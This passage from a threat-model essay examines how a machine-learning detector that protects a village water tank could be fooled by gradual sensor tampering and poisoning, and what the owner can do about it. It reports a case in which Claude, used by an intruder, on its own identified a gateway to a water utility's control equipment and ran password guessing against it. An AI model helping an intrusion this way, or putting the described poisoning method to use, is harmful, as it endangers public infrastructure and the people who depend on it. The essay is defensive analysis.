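The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often people tamper with level sensors. An attacker who knows that the PLC uses the middle reading will alter two sensors or none, so the 0.03 per cent figure applies only to unrelated acts of tampering, which are probably the owner's smallest concern.

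Hiring a second technician doesn't solve the problem, because one of the two still has to service two sensors. If that technician lowers both readings by 4 centimetres, the residuals stay within the 5-centimetre threshold, and at the end of the month the detector learns that sensor 3 normally reads 4 centimetres higher than the others. The technician can then lower both readings by another 4 centimetres, and repeat this each month. After six months, the PLC is holding the water at 2.74 metres while two sensors show 2.50.

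At that rate, the water would need nearly two years to reach the top of the tank. But staff may notice before then that sensor 3 disagrees with the other two and conclude that it is faulty. If they have it recalibrated to match the others, they will corrupt the only accurate sensor themselves. The recalibration would set off an alarm, which they would expect and ignore.

Having a different technician service each of the three sensors would prevent this unless two of the technicians worked together, but that is expensive for a village. It is cheaper to keep one technician and have an operator measure the tank by hand at the end of every service visit, before the technician leaves. A dishonest technician could still set a smart sensor to change its readings later, so the operator should also measure on days the technician can't predict.

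### How much the attacker knows

The owner also has to decide whether to assume a white-box attacker. One reason to do so is the risk of a stolen copy. Another, given in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, is that state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial plants, so a very knowledgeable attacker is realistic. Keeping the retraining dates secret wouldn't help much, because the attacker can estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and wait longer than that before each new step.

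Two reports from 2026 suggest that AI tools have made some of the required knowledge easier to get. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January. The intruder showed no real knowledge of control systems and used Anthropic's Claude to explore the network. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the control equipment without being told to look for one, and looked up the vendor's documentation. It then ran a large automated attempt to guess the server's password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control system.

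The second report came in August. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers are using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of PLCs. The five agencies say this dramatically reduces the expertise and time attackers need. The scripts draw on public information and can read and change a PLC's memory.

Both reports have limits as evidence about an isolated plant. The intruder in the Mexican case already had a working connection to the office network, and the US warning concerns PLCs exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Dragos found no new industrial capability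 in the AI's work, but the intrusion it described ended in February, and newer models may do better.

In both cases, AI helped attackers find and use public details of a plant, but did not give them secret ones. The evidence therefore supports assuming that every attacker understands the PLC's manual, but not that every attacker has the detector's weights, which someone still has to steal. Bitton and colleagues' experts rated access to the deployed model file as the hardest capability to obtain, though they were scoring attacks on machine learning systems in general, not on a plant whose files travel by USB drive.

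AI could help an attacker more once the detector has been stolen. Calculating false readings that a neural network will accept takes some skill in machine learning, and a coding assistant could plausibly supply much of it. In Mexico, Claude tested its tools and fixed what failed within hours. An attacker with a stolen detector and some historian data could use the same trial and error outside the plant. None of the 2026 reports describes such an attack, so this remains a guess.

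An owner who tests a detector only against a white-box attacker, who has perfect knowledge, might discard it for failing even though it might still catch a careless technician or an intruder who guesses. That risk is small at the water works. Until the next retraining, even a white-box attacker with two sensors can hide an error of only 5 centimetres, and the tank has 90 centimetres to spare.

The owner should therefore base any conclusion about safety on a test with a white-box attacker, and use a second test with a less informed attacker to decide whether the detector is worth maintaining. If the detector passes only the second test, it can stay as an extra alarm, but the tank's safety shouldn't depend on it.

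### The record of real attacks

None of the real incidents behind this threat model was an attack on a machine learning model in a working industrial plant. Stuxnet and Boden interfered with ordinary control equipment, and fast16 altered engineering software. In the Mexican and Siemens cases, the attackers used AI as a tool.

Attacks that use AI are easily confused with attacks on AI systems. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records the Monterrey intrusion in a database of AI incidents, so an owner who counted such entries might conclude that attackers have already targeted AI in waterworks. ATLAS case studies need similar care because many have nothing to do with industry. For example, two that MITRE added in October 2021 concerned phone apps and anti-virus software.

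These incidents are well-known cases and did not come from a systematic search, so they can't show that no such attack has happened. A successful attack might also be hard to recognise. Staff at the water works could mistake a poisoned detector for one that had adapted to a worn sensor, and few people outside an isolated plant would ever see its logs. The owner can make a later investigation possible by keeping every monthly version of the detector, along with the readings used to train it and the hand measurements from the same month.
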